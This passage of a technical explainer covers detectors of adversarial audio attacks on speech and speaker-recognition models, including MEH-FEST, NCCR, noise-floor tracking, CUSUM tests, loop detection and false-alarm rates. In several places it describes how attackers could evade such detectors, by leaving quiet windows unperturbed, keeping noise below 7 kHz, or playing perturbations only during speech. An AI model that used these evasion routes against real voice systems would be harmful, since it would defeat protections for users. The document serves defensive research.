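One possible fix is to ignore the windows with the lowest energy. If the attacker leaves 30 windows untouched, the 31st-lowest energy should belong to a perturbed window. Zesheng Chen tested a version of MEH-FEST that used this value, and it missed every such attack. After Chen chose a new threshold by hand, the false positive rate was about 16% and the miss rate was about 18%.

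This is probably because harmless clips differ more in their 31st-quietest window than in their quietest. If a new window starts every 10 milliseconds, 30 windows cover about 0.3 seconds. A clip with long pauses still has silence in its 31st-quietest window, but a clip of hurried speech may have part of a word there. Such louder windows raise the mean and the standard deviation, which raises the threshold.

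The revised detector would also be hard to use. With a false positive rate of 16%, it would challenge about one in six of a bank's honest customers. Its threshold was chosen for an attacker who spares 30 windows, but an attacker could spare 40.

MEH-FEST does not measure energy below 7 kHz, so an attacker might also evade it by keeping the perturbation below that frequency. The attacker would have to compute the perturbation under that restriction. Filtering a finished one could ruin it, as Wong and Shen's 7 kHz filter did to many of their muting clips for Whisper. The defender could respond by measuring lower frequencies in the pauses as well, but background noise is usually stronger there.

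### Are ordinary recordings quiet enough?

MEH-FEST depends on harmless recordings having at least one window with almost no sound above 7 kHz. Zesheng Chen's test clips had such windows, but they came from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks read by volunteers. It is unclear whether recordings made on a phone in a kitchen would have them too.

The detectable level of −71 dBFS refers to white noise over the full range from 0 to 8 kHz. The detector measures only the band above 7 kHz, which contains an eighth of that noise's power, or about −80 dBFS. A harmless recording causes a false alarm if its sound in this band never drops below roughly that level.

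Suppose someone speaks at −25 dBFS in a room whose noise is 20 dB quieter, at −45 dBFS. The top band of that noise has to be another 35 dB lower to avoid a false alarm, so it can contain no more than about 1/3,000 of the noise's energy. The rumble of distant traffic might meet this condition. The hiss of a fan or a cheap microphone amplifier probably wouldn't, because it spreads more evenly over the frequencies.

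A designer can recalibrate the threshold for a noisier device, but this makes the detector less sensitive. If a microphone has white noise at an RMS level of 0.001 (−60 dBFS), a perturbation at the same level raises the total energy by only 3 dB, because the energies of independent noises add. A FAKEBOB perturbation limited to 0.002 can raise it by at most about 7 dB, compared with almost 29 dB in Zesheng Chen's example pause. If the device's own noise varies by several decibels between rooms, no single threshold will separate the attacked recordings from the harmless ones.

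#### The audiobooks and MP3

LibriSpeech's recordings came from MP3 files, which could explain part of the silence above 7 kHz. An MP3 encoder saves space by using few or no bits for sounds that a listener is unlikely to notice, which probably include faint high frequencies in a pause. If the encoder used no bits for them, the decoded recording would have almost no sound at those frequencies. FAKEBOB adds its perturbation after decoding, so the perturbation would keep its full range of frequencies.

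In that case, MEH-FEST would partly be detecting that someone had added sound to a decompressed MP3. It would still separate the two sets of LibriSpeech clips almost perfectly, but it could do much worse on recordings that had never been compressed.

The figures for the example pause neither confirm nor rule this out. With the spectrogram settings used above, rounding to 16 bits alone would produce an energy of about 4 × 10⁻⁷. The original pause had 20 times as much, so the band was not empty. But this energy is equivalent to white noise at only −88 dBFS, which is very quiet for a volunteer recording at home. Some volunteers may also have used noise-removal software, which would have a similar effect.

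Zesheng Chen's paper doesn't examine the cause, so the role of MP3 is still unknown. A simple test would be to record speech without compression, compute M, convert the recording to MP3 and back, and compute M again. If the conversion lowers M considerably, the published threshold is too low for uncompressed sound.

Compression after the attack would create the opposite problem. An encoder that removes faint high frequencies from harmless speech may also remove those in the perturbation, which MEH-FEST relies on to detect the attack. A traditional telephone line, with 8,000 samples a second, carries nothing above 4 kHz, so for voice checks over such a line the detector would need to use a lower band, where speech and background noise are both stronger.

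#### Playing the attack through a loudspeaker

Zesheng Chen left attacks played through the air to later work. For these attacks, FAKEBOB raises the perturbation limit from the 0.002 used on files to 0.05, an increase of 28 dB, so that the perturbation survives the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone. The perturbation is then only about 6 to 10 dB quieter than the voice.

Chen and colleagues tested a system that either identifies a voice as one of several enrolled speakers or rejects it. They played the voices at an average of 65 dB, one metre from the microphone, with white noise in the background. MEH-FEST would probably detect noise this loud unless something filtered out its high frequencies. It would have more difficulty accepting an honest user in the same room.

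| Background | Attack success rate | Enrolled speakers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet room | 100% | 0% |
| White noise, 45 dB | 75% | 5% |
| White noise, 50 dB | 70% | 12% |
| White noise, 60 dB | 57% | 30% |
| White noise, 65 dB | 20% | 40% |
| White noise, 75 dB | 2% | 97% |

With noise at 45 dB, the system still recognised 95% of the enrolled speakers' recordings. But that noise is only 20 dB quieter than the voices, so it would exceed the level MEH-FEST can detect in any recording where the speech was above about −51 dBFS. With the threshold from LibriSpeech, the detector would flag nearly all of those honest users.

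Microsoft Azure's speaker verifier may already use a cruder check of this kind. When Chen and colleagues submitted 200 attacked files, it rejected 190 as too noisy. The speech was louder than the perturbation by an average of 8.8 dB in those files and 11.5 dB in the other ten, one of which Azure accepted. Chen and colleagues suspect that Azure measures the noise before it checks the speaker's identity. They add that such a check may also reject ordinary voices when the background is noisy.

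People could also hear the louder attacks. Attacked recordings made at a limit of 0.1 still worked after playback through a loudspeaker, but 84.8% of participants in a listening test heard noise in them, compared with 10.7% for unmodified recordings. MEH-FEST is most useful when someone submits a file or feeds sound directly into the system, because FAKEBOB can then remain faint and the background can be very quiet.

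Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) say in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* that researchers have not tested detectors thoroughly because they had no comprehensive dataset. They offer one, AdvSV 2.0, which includes attacks played through the air and so makes a proper test of playback possible. In such a test of MEH-FEST, the harmless recordings would matter as much as the attacked ones.

### Results on other attacks

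FAKEBOB's random search makes its noise unusually easy to find in the pauses. An attacker with access to the model can compute the exact gradient instead. If the model doesn't use the pauses, the gradient there is zero, so the attack leaves those samples unchanged. It also leaves unchanged any high frequencies that the model doesn't use.

In *NCCR*, Pu, Song and Wang (2025) propose a detector that adds small random noise to the input and measures how much the outputs of the network's units change. They argue that adversarial inputs usually lie close to the boundary between two answers, so noise disturbs them more than ordinary inputs. A small classifier trained on clean and attacked recordings then uses these changes to decide whether the input is adversarial.

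Pu and colleagues compared their detector with MEH-FEST and a vocoder-based detector on LibriSpeech recordings. The vocoder-based detector passes a recording through a vocoder, which rebuilds speech from its features, and measures how much the verifier's score changes. The fast gradient sign method in the table is a one-step version of projected gradient descent. Each cell gives the results for two test conditions.

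| Attack | MEH-FEST | Vocoder | NCCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.76 / 0.71 | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.96 / 0.97 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.97 / 0.96 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.86 / 0.69 | 0.95 / 0.91 | 0.97 / 0.98 |
| FAKEBOB | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.90 / 0.84 | 0.96 / 0.96 |

Of the three detectors, MEH-FEST was the best at detecting FAKEBOB and the worst at detecting the other three attacks, which normally use exact gradients. Pu and colleagues conclude that their own detector generalises better.

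The comparison needs some caution because Pu and colleagues label the two older detectors only as baselines in their results. The names in the table are inferred from their text, which describes MEH-FEST as good on FAKEBOB and poor on the other attacks. They don't name the measure either, although it is probably AUC, which they use for images. Their paper is an unfinished preprint, and the work it lists as still to do includes more detailed results and a comparison of running times. They also don't give the perturbation limits for the speech attacks, so MEH-FEST may have done badly partly because some of the perturbations were fainter than it can detect.

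Unlike MEH-FEST, the NCCR detector needs access to the units inside the network and attacked recordings for training. The version in the table was trained only on attacks made with the fast gradient sign method and still did well on the other three attacks, which suggests that the training examples need not match the attack exactly. Pu and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows about the speech detector.

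How well MEH-FEST would detect the attacks described earlier depends mostly on whether they fill every window. The always-on perturbation of Gong and colleagues fills every window, and its limits of 0.01 and 0.02 are far above the detectable level, so it should cause an alarm if enough of its energy lies above 7 kHz. The muting clip for Whisper and the half-second pulses both leave most of a recording untouched, so they don't change the minimum. The psychoacoustic attack hides its perturbation under louder speech, so it probably adds little noise to the pauses.

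## Finding a faint signal that persists in a live stream

MEH-FEST compares a few seconds of sound with a threshold computed from other recordings. A smart speaker stays in one room for months, so its detector can also compare the room's current sound with its sound an hour or a week ago. An always-on perturbation raises the background level when the attacker switches it on. If the attacker loops it, as Gong and colleagues did, the same waveform also repeats every second.

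Engineers have standard tools for measuring both effects, developed for cleaning up speech and monitoring factories. The steps below apply these tools to adversarial audio, mostly by inference. Only one step, cancelling the perturbation with a sample of the background, has a reported result on an adversarial perturbation.

### Tracking the noise floor while people talk

*Noise Power Spectral Density Estimation Based on Optimal Smoothing and Minimum Statistics* (Martin, 2001) describes a way to estimate background noise without relying on a voice activity detector to find gaps in speech, so that detector's mistakes can't affect the estimate. The method tracks the power at each frequency separately and uses the lowest recent value to estimate the noise. Like the minimum in MEH-FEST, this value usually comes from a pause in speech, but many frequencies also go quiet briefly in the middle of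 a word.

The power in a single frame jumps around a lot, so the method smooths it first:

P_t(k) = α · P_{t−1}(k) + (1 − α) · |X_t(k)|²

X_t(k) is the Fourier transform of frame t at frequency k, and α is a number between 0 and 1. A larger α gives a smoother but slower estimate. The noise floor is then the minimum over the last D frames, multiplied by a correction B:

F_t(k) = B · min{ P_{t−D+1}(k), …, P_t(k) }

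The D frames usually span 1 to 3 seconds, according to Gerkmann and Hendriks's *Unbiased MMSE-Based Noise Power Estimation with Low Complexity and Low Tracking Delay* (2012). The method assumes that speech is absent for part of that time. Ruhr University Bochum's *Noise Power Estimation* explains that speech can't leak into the estimate as long as the window includes a moment of pure noise.

The correction is needed because the minimum of a fluctuating quantity lies below its average. For random noise without smoothing, the lowest of 40 independent power values averages only 1/40 of the true power, an error of 16 dB. If each value is itself an average of 16 independent power values, the lowest is a little over half the true power. The right B therefore depends on both the smoothing and the window length. Martin's first version, from 1994, kept α and B fixed, while the 2001 version adjusts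 both to the signal.

*Enhancement of Noisy Speech* (Martin, 2003) compares the two versions. The table gives the average error as a share of the true noise power. The speech test used three minutes of talking without pauses.

| Noise | 1994, no speech | 2001, no speech | 1994, during speech | 2001, during speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | +6% | −1% | +64% | −4% |
| Vehicle noise | +6% | −2% | +77% | +2% |
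| Street noise | −15% | −27% | +59% | −20% |

An error of +64% is about 2 dB, so with the 1994 version a long conversation could look like a small rise in the noise floor. The 2001 version largely avoids this. When nobody spoke, its estimates for white noise fluctuated by only about 20%, or a little under 1 dB. Both versions do worse on street noise, which is less steady.

Martin's method assumes that the noise is independent of the speech and steadier than the speech. An always-on perturbation fits that description, so the method would count it as noise and F would rise. Noise reduction in a telephone needs a short window because it has to follow changes in the background within seconds. A detector looking for an attack that plays all day can use a window of ten seconds or more, which is more likely to contain a pause in the speech.

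However, over a window longer than the loop, the minimum at each frequency comes from the loop's quietest moment. The perturbation limit doesn't rule out quiet moments, so the floor could rise less than the perturbation's average level suggests.

### Detecting a small, lasting rise

An alarm that fires when the floor exceeds a fixed level will miss a rise smaller than the floor's normal variation. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the excess over many readings. Let x_i be the floor in decibels at reading i, and let μ and σ be its mean and standard deviation during normal operation:

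S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + (x_i − μ)/σ − k)

alarm if S_i > h

The allowance k makes the sum drift downwards when nothing has changed, and the maximum stops it from falling below zero. After a lasting rise of more than k standard deviations, the sum drifts upwards until it crosses h. Designers usually set k to half the rise they want to detect, measured in standard deviations.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, gives an example in which the standard deviation is 5 and the mean rises from 50 to about 56.5. Every reading stays within the usual limits of three standard deviations. With k = 0.5, the sum is 0.14 just before the change. It then climbs to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91, crossing the threshold h = 5 on the fifth reading after the change.

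*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* also gives the average number of readings until an alarm. This version of the test looks for changes in both directions.

| Change in the mean | Alarm beyond three standard deviations | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 38 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10 |
| 2 standard deviations | 6.3 | 4.0 |
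| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects small changes much faster and large ones slightly more slowly. But these settings would produce far too many false alarms at home. Readings from overlapping windows aren't independent, so the detector might take one only every 3 seconds. A false alarm every 465 readings would then mean one about every 23 minutes.

Raising h fixes this at the cost of a longer delay. For a test that sums log-likelihood ratios, *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy* (2025) gives a threshold of ln γ, which guarantees an average of at least γ readings between false alarms. The average delay for a large γ is then about

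delay ≈ ln γ / D

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the readings' distribution after the change to the one before it. If the readings follow a normal distribution and the mean rises by d standard deviations, D is d²/2, so the delay is about 2 ln γ / d² readings. In the form used above, k is d/2 and h is (ln γ)/d. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) notes that no other test has a shorter worst-case average delay for the same false-alarm limit. This holds only when the designer knows both distributions.

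Here is the delay for a detector that takes one reading every 3 seconds and averages one false alarm a month (864,000 readings), with a noise floor that varies by 1 dB.

| Perturbation relative to room noise | Rise in the floor | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3.0 dB | 9 seconds |
| 5 dB below | 1.2 dB | 1 minute |
| 10 dB below | 0.4 dB | 8 minutes |
| 15 dB below | 0.14 dB | 75 minutes |
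| 20 dB below | 0.04 dB | 12 hours |

Gong and colleagues' attack would probably fall near the top of this table. By their figures for a limit of 0.01 and a quiet room, the perturbation would be about 3 dB below the room noise and would raise the noise floor by almost 2 dB, but its actual level at the microphone is unknown.

The bottom rows are unrealistic for a different reason. They require a room whose average noise level stays constant to within a few hundredths of a decibel for hours, while traffic, weather and heating can easily change it by several decibels. A CUSUM would flag each of these changes, and it can't detect an attack that was already running when the designer measured μ. It can show roughly when something changed, and a user could then check whether they had turned on a fan at that time.

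### Searching for repetition

A loop has a property that fan noise lacks: its waveform repeats exactly. A detector can search for this by comparing the recording with a delayed copy of itself. The autocorrelation at a delay of τ samples is

r(τ) = Σ x_n · x_{n+τ} / Σ x_n²

For a one-second loop at 16,000 samples a second, the autocorrelation has a peak at τ = 16,000 and at every multiple of that. If the loop is 10 dB below the room noise, it contributes 0.1/1.1 of the total power, so the peak is about 0.09. In ten seconds of white noise without a loop, the autocorrelation at any one delay typically differs from zero by only 1/√160,000, or 0.0025. The peak is about 36 times as large, so it would be obvious even in a search of every delay from half a second to ten seconds.

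The loop is harder to detect in real recordings because most household noise has more energy at low frequencies, which increases chance correlations, and because speech is much louder than the loop. The detector could reduce both problems by equalising the energy across frequencies and then using mainly the pauses in the speech.

Once the detector has found the loop's length, it can recover the waveform by cutting the recording into one-second pieces and averaging them sample by sample. The loop is the same in every piece, so it stays at full strength, while independent noise partly cancels. Averaging M pieces reduces the noise power by a factor of M, or 10 · log10(M) decibels. Martin gives the same formula for combining M microphones.

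| Repeats averaged | Recording time | Loop relative to the remaining noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | −10 dB |
| 10 | 10 seconds | 0 dB |
| 100 | 100 seconds | +10 dB |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | +20 dB |

After 100 repeats, the noise has fallen by 20 dB and the loop is 10 dB above it. The result is one second of sound that closely resembles the perturbation as it reaches the microphone, altered by the loudspeaker and the room. The same procedure applied to fan noise gives a waveform that keeps shrinking as the detector adds more pieces.

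#### Clock drift

This calculation assumes that the pieces line up. The attacker's phone and the listening device each have their own clock, and no two clocks run at exactly the same speed. If they differ by 50 parts per million (ppm), the loop shifts by 0.8 samples every second. Over 100 seconds the shift is

100 s · 50/1,000,000 = 5 ms

or 80 samples at 16 kHz. The later pieces are then badly out of step with the earlier ones, and the average cancels the loop along with the noise. A component at frequency f cancels completely once the total shift reaches one full cycle. With this drift, that takes 100 repeats at 200 Hz, 20 at 1,000 Hz and only 5 at 4,000 Hz. Averaging more pieces without a correction would therefore leave little of the loop except its lowest frequencies.

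A drift of 50 ppm is plausible. *LibriWASN* (2023), a set of meeting recordings made with several devices, reports clock differences of up to 20 ppm relative to a sound card. It also includes a device slowed to a difference of 109 ppm, because an earlier study had reported more than 100 ppm. Even 20 ppm shifts the loop by 32 samples in 100 seconds.

Steady drift has little effect on the autocorrelation, because neighbouring repeats remain 16,000.8 samples apart throughout the recording. The peak moves by about one sample and keeps most of its height. The detector can find the loop first and correct the drift afterwards, by trying many slightly different loop lengths and keeping the one that gives the strongest average. To keep 100 seconds aligned to within half a sample, it must estimate the clock difference to within about 0.3 ppm. Searching from −100 to +100 ppm in steps of that size means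 testing about 640 loop lengths.

*Sampling Rate Offset Estimation and Compensation for Distributed Adaptive Node-Specific Signal Estimation* (2022) presents a way to estimate and correct differences in sampling rate in networks of microphones. Those microphones all record the same scene, but a detector has no second recording of the attacker's loop to compare with its own.

Longer averages need even more precise corrections, and the drift may not stay constant long enough. The clock differences in *LibriWASN* changed slightly with the devices' temperatures. Moving the attacking phone by 10 centimetres also shifts the sound by almost 5 samples. If the phone's player leaves a slightly different gap each time it restarts the file, the detector has to align every repeat separately.

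### Cancelling a perturbation with a sample of the background

In *Stop Bugging Me! Evading Modern-Day Wiretapping Using Adversarial Perturbations*, Mathov, Ben Senior and colleagues (2020) report trying to remove a looped perturbation. The roles are the reverse of those considered so far. Two people on an internet call add the perturbation to protect their privacy, and the one who wants to detect or remove it is an eavesdropper who transcribes calls automatically and searches the transcripts for sensitive topics.

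A 3-second perturbation was computed against the speech recogniser DeepSpeech, using 2,500 audiobook recordings cut to 9 seconds. During training, it was repeated three times over each recording so that it would work in a loop. In the finished system, a small circuit board between the microphone and the computer adds the loop to the speaker's voice.

The test of the perturbation used recorded debate speeches lasting 168 to 458 seconds. On the speaker's computer, the perturbation was 16.7 dB below the speech. The eavesdropper's software still found 10% of the topics it had found without the perturbation, compared with 36 to 38% when the added sound was random noise at about the same level. After the call passed through Skype, the figures were 20% for the perturbation and 32 to 42% for random noise. This second comparison isn't entirely fair, because Skype made the random noise about 3 dB quieter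 than the perturbation.

Mathov and colleagues found that an eavesdropper could remove most of the perturbation's effect with noise cancellation based on a short stretch of background without speech, taken from the beginning or end of the recording, though this slightly reduced the recording's quality. The method is encouraging for anyone defending a voice assistant, because it needs neither the model nor a copy of the perturbation.

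The evidence is thin, though. The paper gives no error rates for this experiment and doesn't state how long the sample was. It describes the method as adding the same wave with its phase inverted, which would require the exact waveform in the right position. A more common noise reduction method lowers each frequency by its average level in the background sample and works on any steady noise. Without knowing which method the experiment used, we can't tell whether the result depended on the loop.

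As a countermeasure, they also suggest using a voice activity detector to play the perturbation only while someone is speaking. Pauses would then contain only ordinary background noise, so the perturbation would never be recorded alone and minimum statistics would fail too. This would be harder for an attacker with a loudspeaker, who has to detect the victim's speech and start playing before the important part of the command is over. The privacy device avoids this problem because the voice passes through it.

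Playing the loop only during speech doesn't remove the repetition. The shortest debate recording had room for 56 repeats of the loop and the longest had room for 152. If different stretches of speech were independent, averaging them would reduce the speech by 17 to 22 dB, leaving the loop 1 to 5 dB above it. Clock drift wouldn't be a problem on the speaker's computer, because the circuit board uses the same clock to sample the voice and add the loop. But if the loop restarted at every sentence, the detector would have to realign the pieces and would have fewer repeats to average. Mathov and colleagues don't report testing the countermeasure or a search for repetition.

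### Fans, hum and other harmless sounds

Most sounds that persist in a home or office have nothing to do with an attack. The table lists some of these sounds, with properties that might distinguish them. The properties are deductions from how the sounds arise, not measurements.

| Sound | Effect on the noise floor | Does the waveform repeat? | Possible way to recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan or ventilation | Steady rise | No, turbulent air keeps producing new noise | It disappears when the detector averages many pieces |
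| Mains hum | Narrow peaks at 50 or 60 Hz and their multiples | Almost | Most of its energy is at low frequencies |
| Refrigerator | Rises and falls as the compressor starts and stops | Only the hum | The same cycle continues for weeks |
| Looped music or a sleep-sound machine | Depends on the volume | Often exactly | Removing it rarely changes the model's output |
| Sound-masking system | Steady rise, often during office hours | Only if it replays a stored recording | The building's manager knows about it |

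(A sound-masking system plays soft noise through loudspeakers so that people can't easily overhear one another.)

The 20-millisecond perturbation of Gong and colleagues is the easiest to confuse with mains hum, because the two share the same frequencies where the mains runs at 50 Hz. A detector could check how steadily the signal repeats, as well as looking at the higher frequencies. A power grid's frequency varies by hundredths of a hertz as demand changes, and 0.01 Hz is 200 ppm of 50 Hz. A digital player's clock normally varies much less.

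A sleep-sound machine that loops a short recording of rain is the hardest case. Its sound is faint and continuous and repeats exactly, so neither the noise floor nor the autocorrelation can separate it from an attack. But it differs from an attack in its effect on the model, so the detector can subtract the averaged loop from each command, run the model on both versions and count how often the output changes.

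Subtracting harmless noise would also change some classifications, because any noise causes errors. Suppose subtracting the loop always restores the correct word, and the error rates are 78% with the perturbation and 31% with random noise, as in Gong and colleagues' unaligned offline test at a limit of 0.02. A detector that raises an alarm when at least six of ten commands change would then catch the perturbation about 95% of the time and flag the harmless loop about 5% of the time. The gap between the error rates was narrower when the audio was played through the air, so the detector would need more commands to be as accurate.

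A fairer comparison would replace the loop with random noise of the same level and spectrum instead of silence. If the model makes far more errors with the loop than with the noise, the exact waveform is causing the extra errors, as one would expect from an adversarial perturbation. This test requires an extra run of the model for every version of a command, but only after the detector has found a persistent loop.

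## Setting the threshold and measuring false alarms

If a sleep-sound machine triggers the detector every night, the owner will soon turn the detector off. How often false alarms occur depends on the threshold and on how many times a day the detector compares a score with it.

### From a score to an alarm

All the detectors described so far reduce a recording to one or more scores, such as a confidence, an energy or a correlation. For a single score, the designer computes its value on n harmless recordings and sets the threshold at the kth highest. A new harmless recording from the same source then exceeds the threshold with an average probability of k/(n + 1).

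The actual false positive rate depends on which recordings the designer collected. It typically differs from the average rate by about 1/√k of that average. With 1,000 recordings and k = 10, a designer who aims for 1% will usually get between 0.7% and 1.3%. With 10,000 recordings and k = 100, the range narrows to between 0.9% and 1.1%.

A designer with fewer recordings can fit a curve to the scores and use its tail to set the threshold. But few or no scores fall in the tail, so the data can't confirm its shape.

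### How many false alarms a day?

A device that decides every half second makes 172,800 decisions a day.

| False positive rate per decision | False alarms |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1,728 a day |
| 0.1% | 173 a day |
| 0.01% | 17 a day |
| 0.00058% | 1 a day |
| 0.000083% (8.3 × 10⁻⁷) | 1 a week |

Developers of wake-word detectors have the same problem and usually count false alarms per hour. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Toward Elastic Speech Inference*, compute a score every 0.1 seconds, or 36,000 times an hour. They chose thresholds that gave at most 0.5 false alarms an hour on validation recordings. On separate test recordings, two versions of their detector had 0.47 and 0.26 false alarms an hour. *Howl* (2020), which describes a wake-word detector for Firefox's voice assistant, accepts four false alarms an hour.

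Even 0.26 false alarms an hour is about six a day. These tests used recordings of people talking, though, and most homes are silent for much of the day, so the daily count in a home would probably be lower. An attack detector could instead raise more false alarms in a quiet home, because it checks silence and faint noise most closely.

Kim and colleagues also group neighbouring windows above the threshold into one event. Without grouping, a fan that triggers the persistence rule for eight hours would count as 57,600 false alarms. But with grouping, an alarm that stays on for a month also counts as one event, so a designer should report the share of time spent in alarm as well as the number of events.

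Checking only spoken commands makes the requirement much easier to meet. If a household gives 30 commands a day, a 1% false positive rate means about two false alarms a week, and reducing that to one requires a rate of 0.48%. Checking only commands works for a rule that compares the model's output with the audio of a command, but a rule that looks for changes in the background still has to run all day.

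### How long a test has to run

A test with no false alarms doesn't prove that the false positive rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of no false alarms in n independent recordings is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, MEH-FEST's 120 clean clips without an alarm are consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2.5% (3/120). For a device that makes two decisions a second, one false alarm a week is a rate of 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ per decision. To show that the device's rate is no higher than that, the designer needs 3/(8.3 × 10⁻⁷), or about 3.6 million, decisions without an alarm, which takes three weeks.

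A good detector can easily fail this test. A detector that averages one false alarm a month has about a 50% chance of running for three weeks without any. The designer can run a longer test that allows some false alarms, provided they set the number allowed before the test starts.

| False alarms during the test | Weeks needed to show at most one a week |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 |
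| 3 | 7.8 |

These figures assume that false alarms occur independently and at a constant rate. In practice, neighbouring windows contain much of the same sound, so deciding ten times a second instead of twice gives five times as many decisions but hardly any more evidence. The rate can also change with background noise, and a quiet three weeks in February won't include the sound of a fan that runs in July.

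Using 21 homes for one day each also gives three weeks of audio, with more variety in rooms and appliances, but it gives only an average false alarm rate. If one home has a false alarm every hour and the other 20 never have any, the average is about eight per home per week, which doesn't match the rate in any of the homes.

### What share of alarms is real?

Even a rarely wrong detector can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rarer still. Let π be the share of inputs that are attacks, d the share of attacks that the detector catches, and f its false positive rate. By Bayes' rule, the share of alarms that are real is

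dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms are the limiting factor in the performance of systems that look for intruders on computer networks. Axelsson (2000) illustrates this with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease affecting one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease.

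Nobody seems to have published a count of real-world audio attacks, so any value of π is an assumption. The table gives the share of alarms that are correct for a detector that catches 90% of attacks.

| Assumed share of attacks | f = 1% | f = 0.01% | f = 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as in many test sets | 98.9% | 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 8.3% | 90% |

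If one command in 100,000 is an attack, a household that gives 30 commands a day would be attacked about once every nine years. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and has a 1% false positive rate would produce about 1,100 false alarms for every real one. Raising the detection rate to 99% would only reduce that to about 1,000, while lowering the false positive rate to 0.01% would reduce it to about 11.

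Other security researchers have run into this problem. In *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a detector of malicious computer commands produced far more false positives on live data than its developers had expected. They later attributed this to the low share of malicious commands.

### Combining alarms

A designer can combine the quiet-confidence and persistence rules by requiring both to flag a window, which reduces false alarms, or by accepting a flag from either, which catches more attacks. Suppose each rule flags 1% of harmless windows and catches 90% of attacks. Requiring both would then flag at most 1% of harmless windows and catch 80% to 90% of attacks, while accepting either would flag 1% to 2% of harmless windows and catch at least 90% of attacks.

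| | Both rules must fire | Either rule is enough |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, if independent | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| False positives, possible range | 0 to 1% | 1 to 2% |
| Attacks caught, if independent | 81% | 99% |
| Attacks caught, possible range | 80 to 90% | 90 to 100% |

The 0.01% figure comes from multiplying the two rates, which is correct only if one rule's false alarms are no more likely when the other rule fires. These two rules probably share a cause of false alarms, since a fan in an empty room could set off both.

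Suppose the fan runs during 1% of windows. Each rule fires in half of those windows and in 0.5% of the others, and the two rules are independent within each group. Each rule then has a false positive rate of just under 1%, but both fire together in 0.25% of all windows, about 25 times the rate given by multiplying their individual rates.

*A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) shows how much combining real detectors can help. Its method compares a recogniser's transcript with those of up to three other recognisers, on the theory that an attack computed for one will not fool the rest.

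| Additional recognisers | False positive rate | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.25 to 1.71% | 0.34 to 0.50% |
| Two | 0.08 to 0.29% | 0.21 to 0.29% |
| Three | 0.04% | 0.21% |

Multiplying the three single-recogniser false positive rates would give 0.000016%, thousands of times lower than the measured 0.04%. This comparison is rough because a trained classifier combines the recognisers' results instead of requiring them all to disagree. Using a trained classifier also explains how the detector could miss fewer attacks as its false positive rate fell. The published false positive rates are all consistent with a test set of 2,400 harmless recordings. If the set was that size, 0.04% would be a single false alarm, and the true rate could be as high as 0.2%.

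According to *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), smart speaker manufacturers have added a second wake-word check in the cloud to limit the consequences when the small model on the device responds to the wrong sound. Both checks receive much the same audio, so a word that sounds very similar to the wake word could pass both. In *Howl*, where the wake phrase was "hey, Firefox", the word "Firefox" alone caused at least 90% of the false positives.

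#### Several alarms in a row

If decisions were independent, requiring three alarms in a row would reduce a 1% false positive rate to 0.01³, or one in a million, and the device would have a false alarm about every six days.

But whatever caused one false alarm is usually still there half a second later. If each false alarm has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the device has about 350 runs of false alarms a day. About 64% of these last for at least three decisions, which leaves around 220 false alarms a day.

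Spacing the decisions further apart reduces false alarms from brief noises such as a passing lorry, but not from steady ones such as a fan. It also delays the response. A detector can still catch an always-on attack after waiting ten minutes, but the half-second pulse and the muting clip for Whisper end before it has made three separate half-second decisions.

### What should an alarm trigger?

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the device does after an alarm. It can refuse the command, ask the user to confirm it, or record the event and carry on.

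Refusal is the most disruptive response, and against a denial-of-service attack it gives the attacker what they want. In *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials*, Ning, He and colleagues (2025) make a similar objection to detectors of ultrasonic attacks, which interrupt normal use by disabling the voice assistant when they detect one.

Confirming a command takes a user a few seconds. Nextgov's *The Demon Voice That Can Control Your Smartphone* (2017) reports on researchers who hid commands in distorted sound and considered defences. They concluded that notifying the user isn't enough, because people can easily ignore a notification or miss it in other noise. They thought asking for confirmation was somewhat better.

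A device could ask the user to confirm a flagged command only when the action is risky, such as unlocking a door or sending money. If a household gives two such commands a day, a 1% false positive rate means one unnecessary question every 50 days on average. The user should confirm with a button or a phone instead of by voice, because an always-on perturbation could garble a spoken "yes", and an attacker who can play a command can also play a "yes".

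Some false alarms may be useful. *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a detector that processes a recording in several ways and checks how the prediction changes. The classifier was right about 92.7% of the harmless recordings that the detector passed, but only 40.4% of those it wrongly flagged. Asking the user to repeat a flagged command would often have prevented an ordinary classification error.

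Many more false alarms are acceptable for logging, because it doesn't interrupt anyone. Logging suits the persistence rule, because the log shows when a faint signal started. A device could use a low threshold for logging and a higher one for asking questions. Logging alone doesn't protect the command the user is giving at the time.

### Choosing the test recordings

The recordings used to set the threshold must be different from those used to test it. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that choosing a threshold on the test data can make results look much better than they will be in use.

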